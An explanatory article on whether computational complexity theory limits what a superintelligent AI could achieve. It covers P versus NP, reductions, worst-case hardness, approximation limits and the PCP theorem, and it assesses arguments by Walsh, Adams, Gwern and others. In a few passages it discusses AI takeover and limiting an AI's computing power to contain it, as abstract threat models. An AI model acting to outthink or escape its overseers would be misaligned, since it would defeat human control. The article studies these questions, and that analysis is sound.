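# Does computational complexity limit what a superintelligent AI could do?

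## What complexity theory measures, and the claim built on it

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources computers need to solve problems. Some critics of AI risk conclude from it that many important problems are so hard, in the theory's mathematical sense, that even a machine far cleverer than any person could do little better on them than people can. The claim has no settled name, but "the ceiling argument" is a convenient one.

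The idea dates back to at least August 2005, when Phil Goetz argued on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI, that each added layer of abstraction exponentially increases the computation that reasoning requires. He concluded that people could stop an AI from outthinking them by giving it a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power. Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), agreed that complexity theory matters, but thought that limiting the AI's computing power would achieve little if the interesting problems have good approximate solutions.

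Better-known people have since made versions of the claim. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that no AI will bootstrap itself to godlike ability almost instantly, because most real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Computational complexity is also one of six arguments against runaway machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), who held that even exponential improvement cannot overcome it. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, found complexity reassuring about jobs, in a passage that Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and disputes at length. Most recently, Keith Adams (2026), who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research laboratory, proposed in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hard problems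 limit any possible AI just as they limit people.

These writers do not all draw the same conclusion. Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years and denied only that their intelligence would undergo runaway growth. Adams goes further and doubts that any entity could handle information as nimbly as people discussing AI risk assume.

### Instances, sizes and growth

A "problem" in complexity theory is a whole family of questions. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. One particular list, with its distances, is an instance. The instance size, written n, is the length of the instance's description, though for convenience people often let n stand for the number of cities. Another standard example is 3-SAT, where an instance consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions with three terms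 each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition.

The obvious way to solve both problems is to try every possibility. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips, or 181,440 for ten cities and about 60 million billion for twenty.

Theorists describe such growth with "big-O" notation. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. A program that takes 3n² + 50n steps is therefore O(n²). The notation is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how running time grows as n goes to infinity. By design, it leaves out constant factors and small cases, so two programs can have the same big-O even if one runs a thousand times faster than the other.

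Complexity theory still captures a great deal despite all it discards, as the running times below suggest. They assume a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 nanoseconds | 50 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds |
| n² | 100 nanoseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| 2ⁿ | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

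Now suppose a computer is a million times faster. In the same time as before, a method that takes n² steps can handle instances a thousand times larger. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about twenty more variables, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Much of the ceiling argument's appeal comes from this arithmetic. If the number of steps needed for thinking grows like the bottom row of the table, a vast advantage in speed barely increases the size of the problems a machine can solve. But the arithmetic assumes that the faster machine keeps using the same method.

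Theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in the input size n (n, n², n³ and so on), and inefficient if the time grows exponentially. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of multiplying two n-digit numbers, which takes about n² steps by the method taught at school. The fastest known way for an ordinary computer to do the reverse, finding the prime factors of an n-digit number, takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. The line between efficient and inefficient hardly depends on the details of the computer. Aaronson concedes that it can mislead, since an exponential method that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than a polynomial one that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at any practical size. Such cases are rare enough in practice that theorists have become comfortable with the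 line.

### Worst cases and average cases

Statements about a problem's difficulty usually concern the worst case, the hardest instance of each size. Average-case difficulty, the typical number of steps over a stated distribution of instances, can be very different. Gwern gives the example of sorting. Quicksort can take on the order of n² steps to sort a maliciously arranged list of n items, while merge sort never needs more than about n log n. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it is faster on most lists.

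The same gap exists for 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem. No known method solves every large instance of either in reasonable time, yet engineers solve 3-SAT instances daily when they check software, and logistics companies plan routes with travelling-salesman programs. They rely partly on heuristics, methods that often work well but are not guaranteed to do so on every instance. A worst-case result does not show how common the hard instances are, so anyone applying one to an AI must also argue that the AI will encounter them.

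### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers someone can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. 3-SAT is in NP because anyone given a setting of the variables can quickly check the conditions one by one. The travelling salesman problem is in NP when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, so that everything easy to check is also easy to solve.

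Reductions connect the problems that complexity theory studies. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Theorists call such a group a clique, and nobody knows a way to find large cliques that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

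A textbook method turns any 3-SAT instance into a problem about finding cliques. For an instance with m conditions, the method draws three points for each condition, one per term. It joins two points with a line if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other, as "A is true" and "A is false" would. A clique of m points, all joined to one another, then picks one term from every condition without contradiction, and making those terms true satisfies every condition. Conversely, any setting that satisfies every condition yields such a clique. Drawing the points and lines takes little time, so a fast way of finding cliques would also give a fast way of solving 3-SAT.

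A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT and the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem are NP-complete, while finding the shortest trip is NP-hard. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would prove that P = NP and make all of them solvable in polynomial time.

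One problem in the family, deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols, shows why people connect this mathematics with intelligence. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about it in 1956. A computer could search all 2ⁿ strings of symbols, but for n = 1,000 the universe would decay before the search finished. According to Aaronson, Gödel saw that nobody could rule out a much faster method, and that such a method would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Nobody has found a fast general method since. Mathematicians and AI systems still find proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but each proof settles a single instance, while P versus NP concerns a method for all of them.

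### Undecidable, proved hard and conjectured hard

Walsh states the argument briefly, moving in two sentences from problems that take too long to solve to problems that no computer can solve at all. Such discussions involve three kinds of limit, which support very different conclusions.

Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. The classic case is the halting problem: given a program and its input, decide whether the program will ever stop. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, sets out the proof, which goes back to Alan Turing:

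1. Suppose that a perfect predictor exists, a program that always outputs the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program that runs the predictor on the new program itself and then does the opposite. If the verdict is "stops", it loops forever. If the verdict is "runs forever", it stops.
3. Whichever verdict the predictor outputs is wrong, so there is no perfect predictor.

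No increase in intelligence or computing power can overcome this limit. But the theorem only rules out a method guaranteed to work on every input. As Zhang points out, it does not make each individual instance unsolvable. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints one word and ends will stop. The limit also applies to people if their reasoning is a process that a computer could carry out.

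Other problems are solvable, but mathematicians have proved that solving them takes at least a certain number of steps. Sorting is again a simple example. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and a comparison of two items has only two outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. Any method that works only by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is roughly n log n. The bound is unconditional, but it applies only to such methods, and a program written to sort whole numbers within a limited range can use their digits and go faster. A recent and much deeper result has a similar restriction. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions. Computational Complexity notes that this covers circuits built from arithmetic operations, and that nobody has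 a matching proof for circuits that work on individual bits.

Other problems provably need exponential time on any ordinary computer. One is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board, where n can be any whole number. Actual chess has a single board size, so even this theorem doesn't directly limit how well a machine can play it.

The hardness of 3-SAT, the travelling salesman problem and the other NP-complete problems is a conjecture. The reductions between them are theorems, but they establish only that if one of these problems can be solved in polynomial time, all of them can. A proof that a task is hard "unless P = NP" is therefore a conditional lower bound, which holds if the conjecture is true. Writers often blur this distinction. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* states that solving NP-hard problems requires exponential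 time. No one has proved that for the NP-complete ones, and Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II* that an OpenAI model refuted a strict version of the claim for 3-SAT, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. Adams, who recommends hardness as a matter of "settled theorems", acknowledges the gap and bases the case on experts' near-unanimous belief that P ≠ NP.

That near-unanimity is real, and P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates why with an example. From the table of connections in a network of friends, one can compute a list of numbers called eigenvalues and measure the gap between two particular ones. The size of that gap surely isn't a reliable test for a large clique,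 but a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out this method and infinitely many others, including ones that nobody has imagined.

Even a proof settling whether P equals NP would not by itself establish the ceiling argument. Fortnow writes that P could equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true even if there are programs "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

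### From problems to agents

The ceiling argument is about superintelligence, which is usually defined without reference to computational complexity. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good added, such a machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses much the same standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A superintelligence is therefore a system that far outperforms the best people in nearly every intellectual field. A machine could meet this definition while failing on most large instances of 3-SAT, provided that people do much worse.

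Complexity theory formally defines hardness but has no accepted formal definition of intelligence. Adams's central argument against worrying about superintelligence is that nobody can prove theorems about an undefined quantity. This is slightly too strong, since Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007, defined as an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. But no program can compute that measure exactly, and complexity theorists have not adopted it. Walsh supposes that intelligence is measurable, but notes that the choice of scale matters a good deal, because exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

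The missing definition also weakens the ceiling argument. A complexity class sorts problems and applies to every solver alike. Adams presents this generality as a strength, and for some purposes it is, but it means that we can't use the class to compare two solvers. Aaronson makes the related point that people have no known special ability to solve the problems theorists call intractable. He writes that factoring large numbers is hard for both people and ordinary computers, "with a definite advantage on the computers' side".

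To argue that hard problems limit AI, one therefore has to add a premise about what intelligent agents do. Goetz's premise is about how much computation abstract reasoning takes. Naam treats designing a better mind as a single problem with its own growth rate, and Adams asserts that hard problems come up often enough in ordinary life to limit an AI. None of these premises is a theorem of complexity theory. Gwern, who rejects the argument, reconstructs it as a chain of such premises linking the hardness of an agent's tasks to the size of its effect on the world.

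## From hard problems to limited agents: the argument premise by premise

The people who make the ceiling argument usually state only some of the premises about agents that it needs.

### The case for a ceiling

The argument starts from the true premise that, if P ≠ NP, no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Adams stresses that this limit applies even to algorithms nobody has thought of yet, including any that a superintelligence might devise. Hard problems also seem to be common. Adams's examples include planning a route and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, adds scheduling, optimal planning and simulation, where the number of candidate solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Raye accepts that a superintelligence might search with better heuristics than ours,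 but points out that the problems' complexity class would stay the same.

The argument then needs a reason why extra ability would not help much. In the 2005 mailing-list discussion, Goetz held that adding knowledge or layers of abstraction exponentially increases the computation that reasoning requires. Särelä, who was more careful about which problems are hard, wrote that problems that provably need exponential time are relatively rare, but many interesting problems are NP-hard. An AI, Särelä added, would have no "philosopher's stone" for computing things faster than they can be computed.

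Walsh notes that even exponential growth in an AI's performance would be too slow for algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially. If computing power doubled every year, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps could handle one more item each year in the same running time. With a method that takes n! steps, each additional item would take longer to reach than the last. Going from 20 items to 21 requires 21 times more computing power, which would take over four years, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 would take about ten.

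The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy once went further than any of them, arguing in a 2015 paper that if P ≠ NP, some classes of problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from extra hardware and "not higher intelligence". In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he quotes that paper but is less convinced by the argument, because a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggested that quantum computers could avoid most complexity limits. This is too optimistic, since theorists conjecture that some NP problems are hard even for quantum computers, according to Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017).

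Myhrvold (2018), in *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, used hard problems to make a more modest point about jobs. In the 1960s NASA employed people called "computers" to do calculations by hand. Machines took over that work, yet NASA came to employ far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had ever had human computers. Each increase in computing power makes another class of problems solvable, and theorists know that some problems will always be too hard, so Myhrvold saw no end in sight to the work of extending what computers can solve. He thought intelligence is similarly a "constellation" of tasks of very different difficulty, some of which AI will master long before others. He did expect machines to become smarter than people one day, though not in the foreseeable future.

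This reasoning shows that hard problems will leave some work undone, but it doesn't show that people will be better at that work than machines. Gwern objects that chess and Go are computationally hard in the sense Myhrvold means, and that machines now play both far better than people do. Research mathematics has since moved in the same direction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with computer-checked proofs.

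### The missing premises

Gwern tries to fill in everything the ceiling argument leaves out. Slightly condensed, the result is a chain of six premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than other agents.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
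5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.

Together, these premises would imply that AI will have only small long-term consequences. Few people would defend the whole argument. Walsh, for example, expected AI to have a large impact on work and war. But anyone who wants to conclude from complexity theory that advanced AI will not matter much needs all of these premises, or something like them.

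Complexity theory is relevant to the claims that agents mostly face hard tasks, that they can solve only small instances, and that the best agent is therefore only slightly ahead. The premises about rewards, the long run and the number of AIs are about economics and competition, so the theory has no bearing on them. Gwern disputes these premises partly because small advantages often decide who wins.

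### Hard problems and particular instances

Gwern's list of supposedly hard tasks includes training neural networks, the systems behind most current AI. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) presents Blum and Rivest's 1992 theorem that training is NP-complete even for a network of three artificial neurons, two of which feed into the third. The problem is to decide whether such a network can correctly label every example in a given list, where each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1.

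Companies routinely train networks with billions of connections, so such a theorem does not settle what agents can do. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* points out, the result concerns the worst case and does not make every practical instance hard. It also concerns training a fixed, tiny network perfectly. Engineers only need a network that works well, and they can choose a larger one if the first is not good enough.

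NP-hardness describes the difficulty of solving an infinite family of instances with one method, so no single instance is NP-hard. For any one instance, a trivial program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. This is the main objection in *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post which argues that an agent may be able to exploit some regularity in the instance it faces, or avoid needing the answer.

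The same goes for undecidable problems. Besides the halting problem, Zhang gives the example of finding the shortest program that outputs a given string. No program can do this for every string, but an AI can find short descriptions of many strings, as ordinary file compression does.

Regularities in an instance can make it much easier to solve. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Rintanen, whose planning program translates planning tasks into true-or-false conditions of the kind used in 3-SAT. One task, from a standard set of problems about satellites, became an instance with almost 20 million variables. The number of possible settings has about six million digits. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. That instance is large by any ordinary standard, so the premise that agents can solve only small instances of hard problems is false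 as stated, though it might be true of the hardest instances.

A defender of the ceiling argument therefore has to show that agents often encounter hard instances. Aaronson's survey gives two good reasons to think they do. One is cryptography, where people deliberately choose instances that are hard to solve. The other is that our experience is biased. People feel that heuristics nearly always work partly because they don't attempt searches they consider hopeless. In a separate post, *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson adds that asking for the best possible solution often "has a way of finding the hard instances for us".

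One of Aaronson's examples of a search nobody would attempt by brute force was for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis up to a billion lines long. AI has nevertheless found particular proofs that matter to mathematicians. One that Genewein and colleagues mention shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force added, can blow up in finite time. A problem that is hopeless in general can have important instances that can be solved. It is much harder to tell in advance which instances those are, and one success is little evidence of how many remain.

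### What a million times more computation buys

The claim that the best agent is only slightly ahead rests on the arithmetic by which a million-fold gain in speed adds only about 20 variables to a 2ⁿ method. More generally, suppose that a method takes cⁿ steps and that a computer can perform T steps in the time available. The largest instance it can handle is

n = log T / log c.

For an exponential method that takes cⁿ steps, multiplying the computing power by K adds log K / log c to the size of the largest instance it can solve in a given time. For a method that takes n² steps, the same increase multiplies that size by the square root of K.

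| Steps needed | 1,000 times more computation | A million times more | A trillion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 10 more variables | 20 more variables | 40 more variables |
| 1.3ⁿ | 26 more variables | 53 more variables | 105 more variables |
| n² | 32 times the size | 1,000 times the size | a million times the size |

A million-fold increase is plausible. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Ten years of growth at that rate multiplies computation by about a million.

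In cryptography, a gain of 20 variables is slight. Suppose an attacker must try every possible 128-bit key and has a computer that can try 2⁶⁰ keys in the time available. A computer a million times faster can try 2⁸⁰, which still falls short by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. The code's designer can also cancel the attacker's gain by making the key 20 bits longer. The gain is also slight in exact simulation of quantum systems on ordinary computers, because the computation required by the general method doubles with each extra two-state particle. Adding 20 particles still leaves the simulation far from an exact model of a protein.

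But the same standard makes today's computers look only slightly more capable than a person calculating by hand. A person who carries out one step per second for 24 hours completes 86,400 steps, enough for a 2ⁿ method to handle 16 variables. A computer that performs a billion steps per second can handle 46 in the same time. That is a gain of only 30 variables, yet nobody thinks that replacing hand calculation with computers made only a slight difference.

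The method determines how many extra variables a machine can handle, but how useful they are depends on whether any valuable problems fall between the old limit and the new one. If a hospital's schedule requires 70 yes-or-no decisions and no shortcut works, a machine that can handle 80 will find the best schedule and one that can handle 60 will not. If the schedule requires 7,000, both machines will fail, and the hospital will use whatever good schedule it can find.

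### Ways around a hard problem

The table assumes that all agents use the same method and differ only in computing power. In practice, an agent can get more out of the same computer in many ways, several of which don't contradict any theorem.

The simplest approach is to reduce the constant factors that big-O notation leaves out. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who programmed four methods for finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. Knuth expected the most sophisticated one to be fastest because it examined much of the data only half as often, but it was two to three times slower than a much older method, mainly because of a large constant factor. Gwern adds that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. By the arithmetic above, a thousandfold speedup lets a 2ⁿ method handle only ten more variables,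 so such gains matter most for tasks whose running time grows slowly. Gwern also mentions quantum computers, but they are a poor example because their advantage is that running time grows more slowly on certain problems, and their individual operations are slower than those of ordinary computers.

Another way is to use randomness and accept a small chance of error. A common test of whether a large number is prime picks a second number at random and does a short calculation with both. If the large number isn't prime, the calculation reveals this at least three times out of four. After twenty rounds with fresh random numbers, the chance of missing it is below one in a trillion. Gwern notes that repeating a randomised method soon makes errors less likely than a hardware fault caused by cosmic rays. Randomness probably doesn't bring NP-hard problems within reach, though, because, as Aaronson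 explains, theorists expect any problem with a fast randomised method to have a fast method without randomness too.

An agent can also specialise. The sorting program Timsort finds stretches of a list that are already in order and merges them. It needs about a million comparisons for a list of a million items that is already sorted. In the worst case, any method based on comparisons, including Timsort, needs over 18 million for a list of that length. But many real lists are partly sorted, and Timsort takes advantage of this.

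Finally, an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself. Nobody then needs to solve the general problem of navigation. Even encryption can be bypassed this way. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post, planted hardware in them and obtained private keys through legal orders or theft, without having to solve the mathematical problem that protects the key.

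People can do all of these things too, and they invented every example above. The examples are good evidence against treating hardness theorems as barriers to real tasks, but they don't show that an AI would be far ahead of us. That depends on whether it would find such opportunities more often than we do.

### Two solvers under the same limit

Better methods can help far more than better hardware. A computer that performs a billion steps per second takes about 32 years to perform 10¹⁸ steps. In that time it can handle 59 variables with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, or 157 with one that takes 1.3ⁿ. It would have to be more than 10²⁹ times faster to handle 157 variables with the slower method in the same time. This comparison is fairly realistic, since the best proven methods for 3-SAT in the early 2020s took about 1.3ⁿ steps. Researchers found those methods by thinking about the problem.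 Yampolskiy's earlier claim that progress on hard problems comes from hardware, and not from higher intelligence, is therefore wrong even for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem.

Someone who knew only that both methods are exponential couldn't tell that one was so far ahead of the other. Similarly, we can't infer from a limit on the best attainable performance how close people already are to it. We can use "human headroom" to mean the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best attainable performance. The premise that a superintelligence would be only slightly ahead of us assumes that human headroom is small on most tasks that matter.

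Chris Paget had already disputed this assumption in 2005. He replied to Goetz that limiting an AI to a hundredth of a person's computing power would work only if the human brain used more than 1% of its theoretical capacity, which nobody knew how to establish. Walsh acknowledges the same difficulty, writing that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to any fundamental limit, but equally little reason to think the limits are far above us.

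Gwern makes the point with a fable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons. One argues that having many more neurons would help a creature little, because finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult. The other replies that this is "a statement about mazes, not about comparing maze-solvers". People face the same mathematics as worms in a maze, but are much better at getting out.

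There is evidence that solvers can differ enormously even when they face the same vast number of possibilities. A reply under *10 quick takes about AGI* observes that designing an engine or a computer processor by trying one design after another would run into a combinatorial explosion. Engineers have designed both, though billions of years of evolution by trial and error had not produced either. The comparison is rough, since evolution was not selecting for processors, but it shows that thinking can replace a great deal of search.

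Aaronson's survey makes the same argument about an AI takeover. P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computers and plausibly human brains, but it does not rule out robots taking over the world. Robots would only have to be smarter than us and have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people; they would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems efficiently. Human mathematics, which Aaronson calls "an extremely hit-or-miss business", relies on such heuristics, and presumably so do planning, persuasion and engineering.

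Aaronson is equally cautious about the opposite case. Even a practical method showing that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one, because P versus NP concerns only creative work whose results a program can quickly check. A program can check a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable program for checking whether a play is as good as Shakespeare's.

This remark shows that "NP-hard" does not imply "no better than people", but it is not evidence that AI will have better heuristics. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They point out that developers can speed up AI systems, enlarge their working memory, copy them exactly and let the copies share what they learn. None of these advantages changes the complexity class of any problem, and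 Genewein and colleagues agree that complexity theory would limit a superintelligence too. Raye, who emphasises the limits much more, concedes that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce "absurd amounts of knowledge".

### Complexity as a rule of thumb

A problem's complexity is often a fair guide to how hard it is in practice. Sorting takes about n log n steps, so we can expect computers to sort very long lists, while simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers is likely to be hard because every known general method takes exponential time. Some critics of the ceiling argument therefore go too far. *10 quick takes about AGI*, for example, asserts that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people.

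Aaronson defends the theory by pointing to a strong correlation, found by computer scientists, between a problem having a polynomial-time method and being solvable efficiently in practice. Most of the problems in P that they care about have methods that take about n, n² or n³ steps. For most of the important problems outside P, every known method takes cⁿ steps, with c well above 1. He grants that the correlation has exceptions, but some disappear with time. When the first polynomial-time method for a problem takes n⁶ or n¹⁰ steps, researchers often find a faster one later, or discover that the method runs much faster in practice than they can prove.

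The rule of thumb also helps people who build AI. For example, exact reasoning about probabilities in large networks of connected events is NP-hard in general, so a designer would be unwise to build a mind that depends on it. Here complexity theory helps predict which designs will fail, but it is less helpful for predicting what a successful design could achieve, because that design will probably use some other method.

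A rule of thumb about problems also doesn't help much in ranking the agents who work on them. It does suggest that both people and machines will struggle to solve large instances exactly, especially instances chosen to be hard. Events so far fit that pattern quite well. In June 2026, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that AI and other advances in computing were delivering most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remained unbreakable.

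Walsh anticipated the reply that AI can get by with heuristics. Walsh grants that much of AI consists of solving problems in practice that are intractable in the worst case, but argues that heuristics also have fundamental limits and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately". Theorems support this claim by showing that for many NP-hard problems, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer reasonably close to the best one unless P = NP.

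## What approximate answers can and cannot escape

Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer to an NP-hard problem, but how close a fast method can reliably get varies enormously from problem to problem. The reply that an AI can settle for good-enough answers is therefore much stronger for some problems than for others.

### Approximation ratios

Theorists measure how close a method comes to the best answer by its approximation ratio. When the goal is to minimize something, such as the length of a trip, a method has ratio r if its answer is at most r times the best possible one on every instance. A travelling-salesman method with ratio 1.5 never returns a trip more than 50% longer than the shortest. When the goal is to maximize something, the ratio is below 1, and a method with ratio 7/8 always achieves at least seven eighths of the best possible value.

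One of Adams's examples of a hard problem, packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, is easy to approximate. The standard method rounds the items' values to a coarser scale and solves the rounded problem exactly. It can get within 1% or even 0.1% of the best value, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of items and the accuracy required.

The travelling salesman problem is harder to approximate, and how much harder depends on the distances. In the general version they can be any numbers, as with air fares, where two short flights may cost less than a direct one. For this version, no polynomial-time method achieves any constant ratio unless P = NP. *Hardness of Approximation* (Ngo, 2006) derives this from the Hamiltonian circuit problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some round trip visits every point of a network once using only the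 network's own lines. Suppose a travelling-salesman method had ratio 100. In a network of n points, let the distance between two points be 1 if a line joins them and 100n if not. If a Hamiltonian circuit exists, the shortest trip has length n, so the method must return a trip no longer than 100n. A trip that included even one unjoined pair would be longer than that, so the method has found a Hamiltonian circuit. The same argument works for any other constant ratio.

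The trick fails in the metric version, where going from one city to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Here a simple method has ratio 2. It first finds the shortest set of lines that connects all the cities, which is shorter than the best round trip because removing one leg from a round trip leaves the cities connected. It then follows these lines around, using each one twice and skipping cities already visited. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently improved the ratio to 3/2. The ratio has barely improved since then. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) gives the best known ratio as 3/2 minus about 10⁻³⁴, and also notes that getting below 123/122 is NP-hard. The best possible guarantee for a fast method could therefore be anywhere from about 0.8% to just under 50% above the shortest trip.

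If the cities are points on a flat map with straight-line distances, finding the shortest trip is still NP-hard. In the 1990s, however, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods that produce a trip as close to the shortest as one likes. The running time is polynomial for any fixed accuracy, but it rises steeply as the accuracy increases.

Finding the largest clique in a network is at the other extreme. A single point is a clique, so in a network of n points, naming any point gives an answer within a factor of n of the best. Building on work by Johan Håstad, David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of n¹⁻ᵋ for any fixed ε above 0. If we apply the formula to a network of a million points, with ε = 1/6, no fast method could reliably distinguish a network with a clique of 100,000 points from one whose largest clique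 has 10.

### Why guessing is hard to beat

In MAX-3SAT, a version of 3-SAT, the goal is to set the variables so that as many conditions as possible are satisfied. Suppose each condition involves three different variables and we set every variable by flipping a coin. The condition "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" fails only if A is false, B is true and C is false. That is one of eight equally likely combinations, so each condition like this holds with probability 7/8. Averages add up even when conditions share variables, so with m conditions, an average of 7m/8 are satisfied.

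A method can also guarantee this score without randomness. It calculates the average number of conditions satisfied when A is true and coin flips set the other variables, then does the same for A false. These two numbers average 7m/8, so at least one of them is 7m/8 or more. The method gives A the value with the higher average, then repeats the process for B and each remaining variable. Once every variable is set, at least 7m/8 conditions are satisfied. With seven conditions, 7m/8 is 6.125, and the number satisfied must be whole, so some setting must satisfy all seven.

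Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio above 7/8 by any fixed amount, even for instances where some setting satisfies every condition. Coin flips satisfy 87.5% of the conditions in such an instance on average, and if P ≠ NP, no cleverer polynomial-time method can guarantee even 88%.

Håstad proved a similar result about equations such as x + y + z = 1, where every variable is 0 or 1 and only the remainder after dividing the sum by 2 counts. Choosing the values by coin flips satisfies half of the equations on average. If all the equations can hold at once, the elimination method taught at school finds a solution quickly. But if the best choice of values satisfies only 99% of them, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 51% unless P = NP. So a few errors in the data can turn an easy problem into one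 where no fast method can guarantee much better than guessing.

The usefulness of such a ratio depends on the task. A delivery company would be content with a route 1% longer than necessary, but an engineer looking for an input that crashes a program can't use one that meets only seven eighths of the conditions. It also depends on how answers are scored. If we count the conditions a setting breaks instead of those it satisfies, no efficient method can guarantee a constant ratio for 3-SAT unless P = NP. When the best setting breaks none, any multiple of its score is also zero, so the method would have to find a perfect setting.

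### The PCP theorem

Ngo writes that theorists knew few results of this kind until 1990. Ordinary reductions don't produce them. For example, the reduction from 3-SAT to cliques yields a clique of m points if some setting satisfies all m conditions, but it yields a clique of m − 1 points if the best setting satisfies all but one. A method that is off by 1% can't distinguish m from m − 1 when m is large, so it wouldn't necessarily solve 3-SAT.

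The PCP theorem, which several computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, supplies the missing gap. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". The theorem leads to limits on approximation as follows:

1. The obvious proof that a 3-SAT instance has a solution is a list of values for the variables. A checker has to read all of it, because a wrong list may break only one condition.
2. By the theorem, one can rewrite the proof in a longer format that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the instance has no solution, every supposed proof fails at least half the time.
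3. Now list every test that the checker might make. Each is a condition on a few bits of the proof, and the number of tests is polynomial in the size of the instance.
4. Treat the bits as variables. If the original instance has a solution, some setting satisfies all the new conditions. If it has none, every setting breaks at least half of them. A fast method that always satisfied more than half of the largest possible number would therefore solve 3-SAT.

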